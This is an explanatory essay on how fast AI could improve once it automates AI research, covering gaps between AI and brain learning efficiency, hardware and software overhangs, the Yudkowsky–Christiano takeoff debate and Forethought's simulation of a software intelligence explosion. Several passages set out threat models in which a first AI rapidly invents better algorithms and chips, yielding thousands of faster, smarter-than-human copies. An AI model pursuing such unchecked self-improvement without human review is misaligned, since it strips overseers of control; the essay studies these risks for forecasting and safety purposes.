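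The range for human variation is based on a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take just over three doublings, or ten times the computation. For the factors marked as guesses, the researchers asked people with relevant expertise to estimate the gains and had others review the answers.

In the discussion of Forethought's paper, a critic asked why better learning rules should be worth at most 30-fold, and not 300-fold or 3 million-fold, when known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. One of the authors replied that this factor covers all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded", and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the published range. The evidence doesn't rule out much smaller gains either.

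### A different starting point

Forethought's March 2025 note used the same method and got about 12 OOMs. It started from GPT-6, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That gave 10^29 FLOP, 5 OOMs more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain gives 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12. The August range has a midpoint of 11 only because it assumes 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^29.

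The March note's assumption about GPT-6 turned out to be wrong. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for its training, about a hundredth of what the note assumed. With that figure, the note's method gives 7 to 13 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10.

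Other leading models used even less. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), though the largest may have used more. 10^26 FLOP is only two orders of magnitude above the figure for a human lifetime.

If developers can automate AI research with 10^27 or 10^26 FLOP, the first system to do so will be 1 or 2 orders of magnitude closer to the brain than in Davidson and Houlden's central case. But they may still need 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP in about 17 months. Software will also improve in those months, so less room for improvement will remain when the system arrives.

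### How much a brain computes

The figure of 10^15 FLOP a second comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report based partly on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith estimated how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms. He also made estimates by scaling up from parts such as the retina, whose work computers can already approximate, and derived a rough upper bound from the brain's energy use.

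Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough with the right software. Carlsmith put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%, but stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Over 10^9 seconds, the plausible range for the brain is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. That is 2 to 6 OOMs below 10^28, exactly the range that Davidson and Houlden use. Their range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the brain, not uncertainty about the AI's training compute. If the AI's training compute is between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, the gap could be anything from zero to 6 OOMs.

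Higher estimates of brain computation would reverse the comparison. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* discusses Tim Dettmers' argument that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10^21 FLOP a second. At that rate, thirty years of brain activity would take 10^30 FLOP, and an AI trained with 10^28 FLOP would already learn 100 times as efficiently as a person. The essay considers Dettmers too confident and treats how much computation brain-like algorithms need as an open question.

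Comparing energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on how much the brain computes. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that 25 years of human life, at about 100 watts for the whole body, uses as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. At 10^13 operations per joule, Forethought's figure for present chips, training with 10^28 FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much energy as 30 years of human life. That ratio happens to match the 4 OOMs, but it reflects the efficiency of both chips and software, so it can't confirm the size of the software gap.

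### What evolution already did

The count of 10^24 FLOP starts at birth, after hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped the brain's structure and learning rules. If part of an AI's training repeats that work, comparing the whole training run with a single lifetime makes the AI look less efficient than it is.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on directly. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's capacity at about 10^9 bits at most, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Genes can therefore specify learning rules and rough wiring but not the strength of each connection, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning after birth.

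A compact set of rules can still be very hard to find. The figure for AI training also leaves out the experiments researchers ran to develop their algorithms, so neither side of the comparison includes the search for a good learning method. That search matters more for how quickly AI could close the gap than for how large the gap is.

Evolution may also have left little room to improve learning in early childhood. If one of the thirty years goes into learning how the physical world works, and no teaching could shorten it, then eliminating the other 29 would speed up learning only 30-fold, whereas the upper estimates for more relevant data and better data together imply 3,000-fold.

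The figure of 10^24 FLOP appeared earlier in Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra gave only 5% weight to forecasting from this figure. That low weight is consistent with expecting the first system to learn much less efficiently than a person.

### No precedent in training efficiency

Davidson and Houlden concede that gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be much bigger than any gains in training efficiency so far. They cite the compute needed to match GPT-2, which fell by 2 orders of magnitude over three years, and say they don't know of a much larger gain.

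Later estimates weaken this objection but don't remove it. Gundlach and colleagues examined a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years, which is 4.3 orders of magnitude, though their own estimate is 3.5. Epoch AI's best guess implies a gain of nearly 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but even that would only reach the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

These gains are also mostly downward, while the range describes upward room. When a reader pointed this out, one of the authors agreed that the mismatch weakens the case against a high limit. But the lack of upward measurements is not evidence for a high limit either.

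The reader also pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. The author answered that transistors started far below what evolution had achieved, so much of their improvement was catching up with biology, whereas up to 10 of the 16 OOMs for AI software lie beyond the brain. Cost is also easier to improve than efficiency. The cost took 36 years to fall that far, halving about every 16 months, so even a gain of that size need not be sudden.

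### The limit for chips

Chips could become 6.5 OOMs more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The maximum is therefore about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Engineers may not get that far, since Forethought cites an estimate that the current approach to making chips allows only about a 200-fold gain. But they could go further with reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information.

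A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is five times better than present chips but nearly 6 orders of magnitude short of the Landauer figure. Biology is therefore also far from this physical limit, and the transistor's history is more relevant than the author's answer suggests. This doesn't show that the brain's learning rules leave similar room for improvement. Mathematicians have proved how many comparisons any sorting method needs, but nobody has proved a useful minimum for the computation needed to learn what a human researcher knows.

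## Whether inefficient first systems create an overhang or a sudden jump

Even if better software could improve AI by many orders of magnitude, developers might need decades to find the improvements. People who expect an overhang think much of the gain would come soon after the first human-level system works.

Salamon (2011) gave an early version of the argument, which relies on spare hardware. If software is the main obstacle to human-level AI, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. By the time they find it, existing computers may be able to run it at well above the speed of human thought, and anyone who has the program can copy it.

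In another version of the argument, the first system wastes most of its computation, and better software can remove the waste without new chips. The same machines will therefore soon run many more systems, or much stronger ones.

### What the argument leaves out

Suppose the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs a whole data centre to run one copy. Programmers then reduce the computing power each copy needs by a factor of 100. The same data centre can now run 100 copies, or perhaps one much larger and more capable system.

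None of this shows that the gain will come soon. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for training, the data centre will reach 100 copies after two years. At threefold a year, it will take a little over four years, and at the steam engine's average rate of improvement, about 225 years.

Whether the change is gradual or abrupt depends on the size of the steps:

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed for a 100-fold gain | Copies before and after the last one |
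|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | About 360 | 99 to 100 |
| 20% | About 25 | 83 to 100 |
| Twofold | About 7 | 50 to 100 |
| Tenfold | 2 | 10 to 100 |
| 100-fold | 1 | 1 to 100 |

A sudden jump requires large steps, but a rapid takeoff requires only that steps of any size follow each other quickly. Two tenfold improvements could come ten years apart, while AI systems that found one small improvement a day could make 360 within a year.

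### Chips left over from training

The example is unrealistic in one respect. Training a modern AI model takes far more computation than running one copy, so a developer with enough chips to train a model can run many copies as soon as training ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction, make this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

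To estimate roughly how many copies could run, suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two, so the same chips could generate up to 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 140,000 copies working around the clock. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

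This hardware overhang exists even without any improvement in software. But the same chips could already run many copies of the previous model. If that model was nearly as good, the new one just replaces those copies with slightly better ones. The change is abrupt only if the new model can do important work that the old one could not.

The first system to do a researcher's job may also need much more computation for each task. If it has to attempt every problem 1,000 times, the 140,000 copies do the work of only 140. A 100-fold efficiency gain would then let them do the work of 14,000.

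Prices suggest how long such a gain might take. If the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found is steady, the price of a newly reached test score falls 100-fold in about 16 months. A gain from software alone would take longer, since part of the price decline has other causes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI could become much more efficient, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person only as much as a large light bulb. This comparison exaggerates the gap in the energy needed to run an AI, because a data centre can run many copies at once. If theirs has 100,000 chips that use a kilowatt each, it uses a million times the 100 watts that a human body does. Divided among 140,000 copies, that is about 700 watts each, or seven times as much as a person. The gap in training energy is much larger.

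### Early and late arrival

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that human-level AI would bring a more abrupt change if it arrived late. They were responding to forecasters who thought cheap computing power would lead to human-level AI within a few decades.

Sandberg summarised their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Progress might therefore depend on a series of rare insights and slow experiments. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as 1,000 working for ten years.

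Suppose a project can spend $1 billion on computers, which today buys just enough computing power to run one human-level AI. If the software is ready now, the project can run one copy, and further growth depends on better or cheaper chips. If the software takes another 20 years and the price of computing halves every two years, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day with the same budget. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently that the AI transition will be both late and smooth.

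Hardware has limited the early case less tightly than this suggests. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to Hernandez and Brown. Computing per dollar would have grown only eightfold over that period if it had doubled every two years. Most of the increase must have come from buying more chips, using them for longer and designing them for AI. In this sense AI had a large hardware overhang in 2012, but developers took years to use it because they first had to raise money and learn how to train on thousands of chips at once.

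The late case assumes that no amount of extra hardware can make up for the missing software. If extra hardware can, developers won't wait for an efficient program. They will build a wasteful system as soon as they can afford one, and it will use most of the chips they have. Few chips will be idle, but the software will have more room to improve.

For example, suppose a human-level system needs 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, and that software could become at most 10^10 times as efficient as it is now. A developer with 10^26 FLOP of training compute reaches the target when software has improved 10,000-fold, with six orders of magnitude of improvement still possible. A developer with 10^28 FLOP reaches it after only a 100-fold improvement, with eight orders of magnitude still possible.

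The same trade-off appears in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. Takeoff in this model always starts at the same level of capability, so reducing one overhang increases another. The software overhang is the largest and is used up fastest, but that result comes from the model's assumptions, not measurement.

The reason AI arrives early therefore matters as much as the date. If better algorithms bring it forward, there will be less spare hardware and smaller software gains left to make, whereas more of the software gains will remain if the cause is bigger data centres.

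Some people have used the overhang argument as a reason to build AI quickly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that early AI would give people more time to adjust as capabilities rise. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. If early AI is safer because hardware is scarce, building more hardware removes that advantage.

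### Whether a worse version comes first

Christiano (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. He expects the slightly worse AI to have already transformed the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. On this view, an inefficient first system doesn't cause a jump, because systems worse than it have already changed the economy.

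Christiano forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that output now doubles about every 25 years. Growth would therefore rise from about 3% a year to 19% before it reached 100%. Even this "slow takeoff" would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. Alexander adds that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

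Christiano expects few large overhangs, mainly because of competition. If a simple change could make an AI product ten times better, some company would probably have made it already. The evidence for this is mixed. Developers of commercial integer-programming software ignored useful published methods for decades, and most of the speedup in the NanoGPT competition came from ideas that were already known. But far less money was at stake in either case than in leading AI models, so those gains may have been easier to overlook.

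Replying to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has precursors but denies that the precursors have a proportional share of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, it was close to doing so but produced very little power. An AI built with 19 of the 20 critical insights may likewise have much less than 95% of the ability of one built with all 20.

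In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that few people had tried to build aeroplanes because the first ones would be worth so little. As an invention becomes more valuable, more people work on it, and unnoticed easy improvements become rarer. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but argued that Christiano also needs to assume that several groups will invest billions of dollars first and that their partial successes will bring large benefits.

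The history of flight fits both Yudkowsky's account, which is about when a machine first works, and Christiano's, which is about when it first matters. The Flyer achieved powered flight without a long series of slightly slower aeroplanes before it, and aircraft then took 16 years to cross the Atlantic non-stop. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about AI because the first system with general human ability might matter as soon as it works. Most of the largest clear jumps in AI Impacts' survey came from later versions of a technology, but a first version can be decisive, as it was with nuclear weapons.

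Economic output may also be a poor measure of AI capability. Yudkowsky argues that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the technology works, and that designing a vaccine faster helps little when trials and approval take most of the time. Capability could then rise gradually for years with little effect on growth, until an AI can act without anyone's permission.

### Thresholds

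A gradual change in a machine can produce an abrupt change in what it does, as in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each fission causes *k* more on average. If *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*), including itself. That is 10 fissions when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once *k* exceeds 1, the reaction can grow until something stops it.

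Just above the threshold, however, growth is slow. With a *k* of 1.001, the number of fissions takes about 690 generations to double, compared with about seven when *k* is 1.1. The speed of growth depends on how far *k* is above 1 and how long each generation lasts. If AI research has a similar threshold, crossing it could begin a period of accelerating progress without causing an immediate jump.

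Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold in intelligence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A fairly small number of genetic changes let people master physics, metallurgy and many other fields that had played no part in their evolution. Alexander notes that neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spacecraft.

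Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could remain unused for millions of years. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they should find such changes sooner and in smaller steps. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will make a jump as large as the human one. But it doesn't show that AI has no similar threshold, because developers can select only for abilities they know how to test.

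The speed of human evolution is also hard to convert into an AI forecast. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and animal evolution began at least 500 million years ago. Alexander applies the same proportion to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. He calls the comparison very forced, and a different starting date for either history would change the estimate.

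*If Anyone Builds It* connects the overhang with a threshold in intelligence. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be just smart enough to invent much better algorithms and chips. These could soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human systems that each think thousands of times faster than people. For this to happen, the first system must be inefficient and also able to find the improvements quickly. Better chips would still take time to manufacture.

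Other participants in the discussion with Christiano disagreed about whether the history of technology is relevant. Rohin Shah suggested starting from how often other technologies have had sudden, large effects. If one in 20 had, the starting estimate for AI would be 5%, and a higher estimate would need evidence that AI is different. Rob Bensinger replied that physics determined the power of the first nuclear bomb, and that the modest effects of the first telescope and steam engine were no guide to it. Bensinger would estimate AI's effects by looking at what human intelligence has done.

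Shah accepted that a bomb based on entirely new physics would justify a higher estimate. But he saw no equivalent in AI, where stronger systems might just be larger versions of existing ones. Their disagreement depends on whether general intelligence requires something that current AI lacks.

### A new design that needs little compute

Some researchers think that inefficient first systems do create an overhang or a sudden jump, and that language models will never become fully general. They expect a learning algorithm more like the brain's to replace them. The human genome is small, and the cortex has a fairly uniform structure. The same kind of brain that evolved for life on the savannah also invented computers, so the algorithm behind it may be quite simple.

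On this view, someone who finds the algorithm could train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to far beyond human ability might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years.

The compute figure is possible but optimistic. If training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over 30 years of learning, this is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP a second, near the bottom of the range Carlsmith found plausible for the brain. If the brain instead performs 10^15 FLOP a second, Carlsmith's central figure, the new algorithm would have to learn about 50 times as efficiently as a person.

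Critics reply that the new algorithm would also have a crude first version. Suppose it needed 1,000 times as much compute as the efficient one, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Several companies can already run a computation that large, so they could build a useful system at large scale well before anyone could do so on a single chip. Developers could also combine parts of the new method with language models, which would make the transition smoother. If software then improved tenfold a year, it would take three years to remove the thousandfold inefficiency. At threefold a year, it would take more than six.

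This reply depends on an incomplete version of the algorithm being useful. There is some support for this from evolution, which tends to keep changes that help an animal at the time, so each of the brain's main mechanisms was probably useful when it appeared. But researchers may discover the mechanisms in a different order, and an incomplete set may then do nothing useful, just as a modern steam engine copied one part at a time may not run until the last part is in place.

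Existing data centres make both a gradual start and a sudden jump more likely. They let developers run a crude version earlier, which favours a gradual start. But if someone finds an efficient version first, the chips to run it on an enormous scale will already exist. A budget of 10^27 FLOP would be 50,000 times what the efficient version needs.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

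In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger asked what might happen if governments paused AI development while chips kept improving. He looked for past cases in which a technology stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because an important input had improved in the meantime. He looked at several hundred graphs and found no clear example.

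The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft engines continued to improve. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend. Jet engines had been widely available to private buyers since about 1958. Few people had much money to spend on record attempts, and Heninger suggests that a more important technology might have adopted the jet engine earlier and improved more smoothly.

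Optical cables showed the expected pattern more clearly, with a pause followed by rapid growth that only returned performance to its old trend. The pause was technical, because the fourth generation of cable required three major changes at once, while most generations required one. This makes it a poor precedent for a government pause, but a better one for an AI design that works only when several parts are in place.

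Heninger gives several reasons overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers may leave a field during a pause. The input may also improve more slowly without its main customer. AI companies buy so many advanced chips that a long pause in AI would probably slow chip development too.

In a comment on the AI Impacts article, a reader objected that many other technologies were limited by research on the technology itself, so cheaper inputs could not help them much until that research was done. If AI is limited mainly by compute, developers could immediately use the compute that became cheaper during a pause. The strong effect of compute on language models supports this objection, so Heninger's search is only weak evidence about a pause in AI.

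Heninger's work is even weaker evidence about inefficient first systems, because Heninger looked for inputs that improved while a technology stood still, not for efficiency that engineers could gain after the technology first worked. Chess is a closer case. It had a software overhang, but programmers and better hardware took about a decade to close the gap.

### How large the steps have been

An overhang produces a sudden jump only if a few improvements release much of it. On a logarithmic scale, the largest single step accounted for about 11% of the total gain in the NanoGPT competition, a little under 40% in the tabular data competition and in matching AlexNet, and half in finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of a million. In the data centre example, where the total gain is 100-fold, these three shares would correspond to largest steps of about 1.7-fold,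 6-fold and 10-fold.

The larger steps mostly came from improving a simple starting point, such as the teaching code in the tabular-data competition. The first AI able to do a researcher's job will probably come from a company that has already tuned its software heavily, which makes smaller steps more likely. A system based on a new design could be much cruder, leaving room for larger steps.

Fast progress also makes it harder for a large step to count as a discontinuity. If efficiency already rises tenfold a year, a sixfold improvement equals only about nine months of progress. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress, which at this rate would require a ten-billion-fold improvement at once.

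The strongest argument for a sudden jump is that some improvements help more at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so developers gained it over several years as they bought more chips. A similar discovery now could bring most of its benefit in one training run, because the chips are already installed. The run would still take weeks or months, and developers would probably see the advantage in smaller tests first, so they would have some warning even if the public had none.

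## Models of rapid takeoff driven by software alone

Davidson and Houlden built a simulation for Forethought to estimate how fast AI could improve its own software. The simulation begins when a company has fully automated its AI research, and the company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Better software gives the company more AI labour, which produces still better software.

Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much labour it supplies. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

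### The time each doubling takes

The core of the simulation is one equation:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

When *r*, the returns to software R&D, is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The other constant, *p*, describes diminishing returns to parallel work. Doubling research labour overnight would multiply the pace of progress by 2^*p*, so if *p* were 0.3, progress would be only 23% faster.

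With an *r* above 1, this equation alone would let software improve without end. To represent the effective limit, Davidson and Houlden lower *r* by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. The simulation needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software R&D (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
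| Diminishing returns to parallel work (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The distance is their estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, converted to years by assuming that effective compute has grown tenfold a year.

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour but speeds up progress only about 15-fold. Thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace about 5.5-fold (30^0.5), because research also needs compute for experiments, which stays fixed. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it another 2.8-fold (30^0.3), because they also duplicate each other's work. A survey of five AI researchers implied a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on the question. Davidson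 and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

### The median case by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has accounted for half of all AI progress. Under these assumptions, a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and the median distance of 11 years equals 88 doublings.

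An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. With an *r* of 1.2 and a *p* of 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the next doubling takes 3.4% less time. Meanwhile *r* falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014:

| Doubling | *r* | Days it takes | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.200 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.186 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.173 | 10.7 | 33 |
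| 4th | 1.159 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 5th | 1.145 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 16th | 0.995 | 8.6 | 152 |

The 16th doubling is the fastest, and progress then slows because *r* has fallen below 1. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress. If every doubling took 11.4 days, software would double 32 times, equal to four years. In the median case, nearly all the speed therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback between AI and research adds only about a tenth.

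Changing the distance to the limit has very different effects depending on *r*. With the other inputs at their medians, the equation gives these amounts of AI progress in the first year:

| Distance to the limit | *r* starts at 0.6 | *r* starts at 1.2 | *r* starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 11 years | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10 years |
| 16 years | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 15 years |

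At an *r* of 0.6, a limit ten orders of magnitude further away makes almost no difference. At 1.2, it increases the first year's progress by about half. At 2.4, the company covers nearly the whole distance to the limit within the year, so that distance determines how much progress it makes. Large room for efficiency gains makes takeoff much faster only if *r*, the returns to research, is also high.

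Researchers at Forethought disagree about the distance from optimal. In the podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts the part of the estimate that relies on the Chinchilla rule, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. A shorter distance would mainly rule out the most extreme results.

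### What the full simulation found

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random inputs from their ranges. These are the shares of runs that fitted a given amount of AI progress into a short period:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Three years of AI progress is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either room for effective compute to grow by 30 orders of magnitude or a new approach that brings large gains without much more effective compute.

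These figures apply only if AI research is fully automated and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also depend on the chosen ranges, and Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

Two variants of the simulation gave similar results for three years of progress. In the first, the company has to retrain its AI from scratch and uses some of its software gains to make training faster, which hardly changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose to 32% in this variant, but it also started with a higher *r* and a more distant limit.

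### Where the value of *r* comes from

The estimate of *r* starts from a measurement in image recognition by Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
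| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training compute stops growing, so no new scale brings new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Some easy improvements will be gone by the time research is automated | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the measured one, but only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments would bring *r* to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

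Davidson and Houlden also made an estimate that counts only savings in the computation needed to run AI. It gave an *r* of 1 to 2, but left out the three downward adjustments at the end of the chain. Including them would lower *r* to between 0.3 and 0.6.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this estimate with others, including those by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill:

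| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

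Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Language models are also the closest to the technology in question, but their range comes from years when training compute grew quickly.

### When more copies are not enough

In Davidson and Houlden's model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

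A software intelligence explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the speed of research. In the strictest case, where doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another and people must do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

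Tadepalli estimates *r* by dividing each rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency. The *r* for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI succeeds at in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

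Both figures were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% of simulations produced one when it was in the fastest fifth. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

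### Whether growing compute inflates *r*

Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives one reason to raise estimates of *r* and one to lower them. Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Some estimates are based on efficiency rising threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, the estimate of *r* roughly doubles. The essay's projected several-fold increase in *r* would require even faster progress.

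But some of that progress came from improvements such as the transformer, whose gains grew as companies trained models with more compute. This source of progress disappears if the stock of chips is fixed. The author now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

The essay says that existing models don't explicitly account for this effect, but Davidson and Houlden had allowed for it by cutting the input *r* from 3 to 1.7. They based the cut on OpenAI's AlexNet comparison, which held performance fixed and gave a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's nine.

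Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect lowers *r* but argues that its size depends on how often companies measure progress. In his worst-case example, which uses invented numbers, researchers discover a design when the largest training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and it saves only about 10% at that scale. A company measures the gain years later at 10^25 FLOP, where the design is four times as efficient as the old one. A fourfold gain is two doublings, while a 1.1-fold gain is about a seventh of a doubling, so an estimate of *r* based on this innovation alone would be nearly 15 times too high.

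Davidson guesses that companies really compare each new model with their software from the year before. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026:

| Scale of the comparison | Compute with 2026 software | Compute to match it with 2025 software | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5-fold |

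The company would report the larger gain, but the smaller one is the right figure for a software-driven takeoff with a fixed supply of chips. The smaller gain is 24% lower when measured in doublings. This correction is small compared with the 15-fold error, but it would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

If the company compared its software every three months and the improvements arrived evenly, the correction would fall to about 7%, and *r* would stay at 1.1. But the transformer's advantage grew faster with scale than that of the software in this example. If all of a year's improvements behaved like the transformer, the yearly correction would be about a third.

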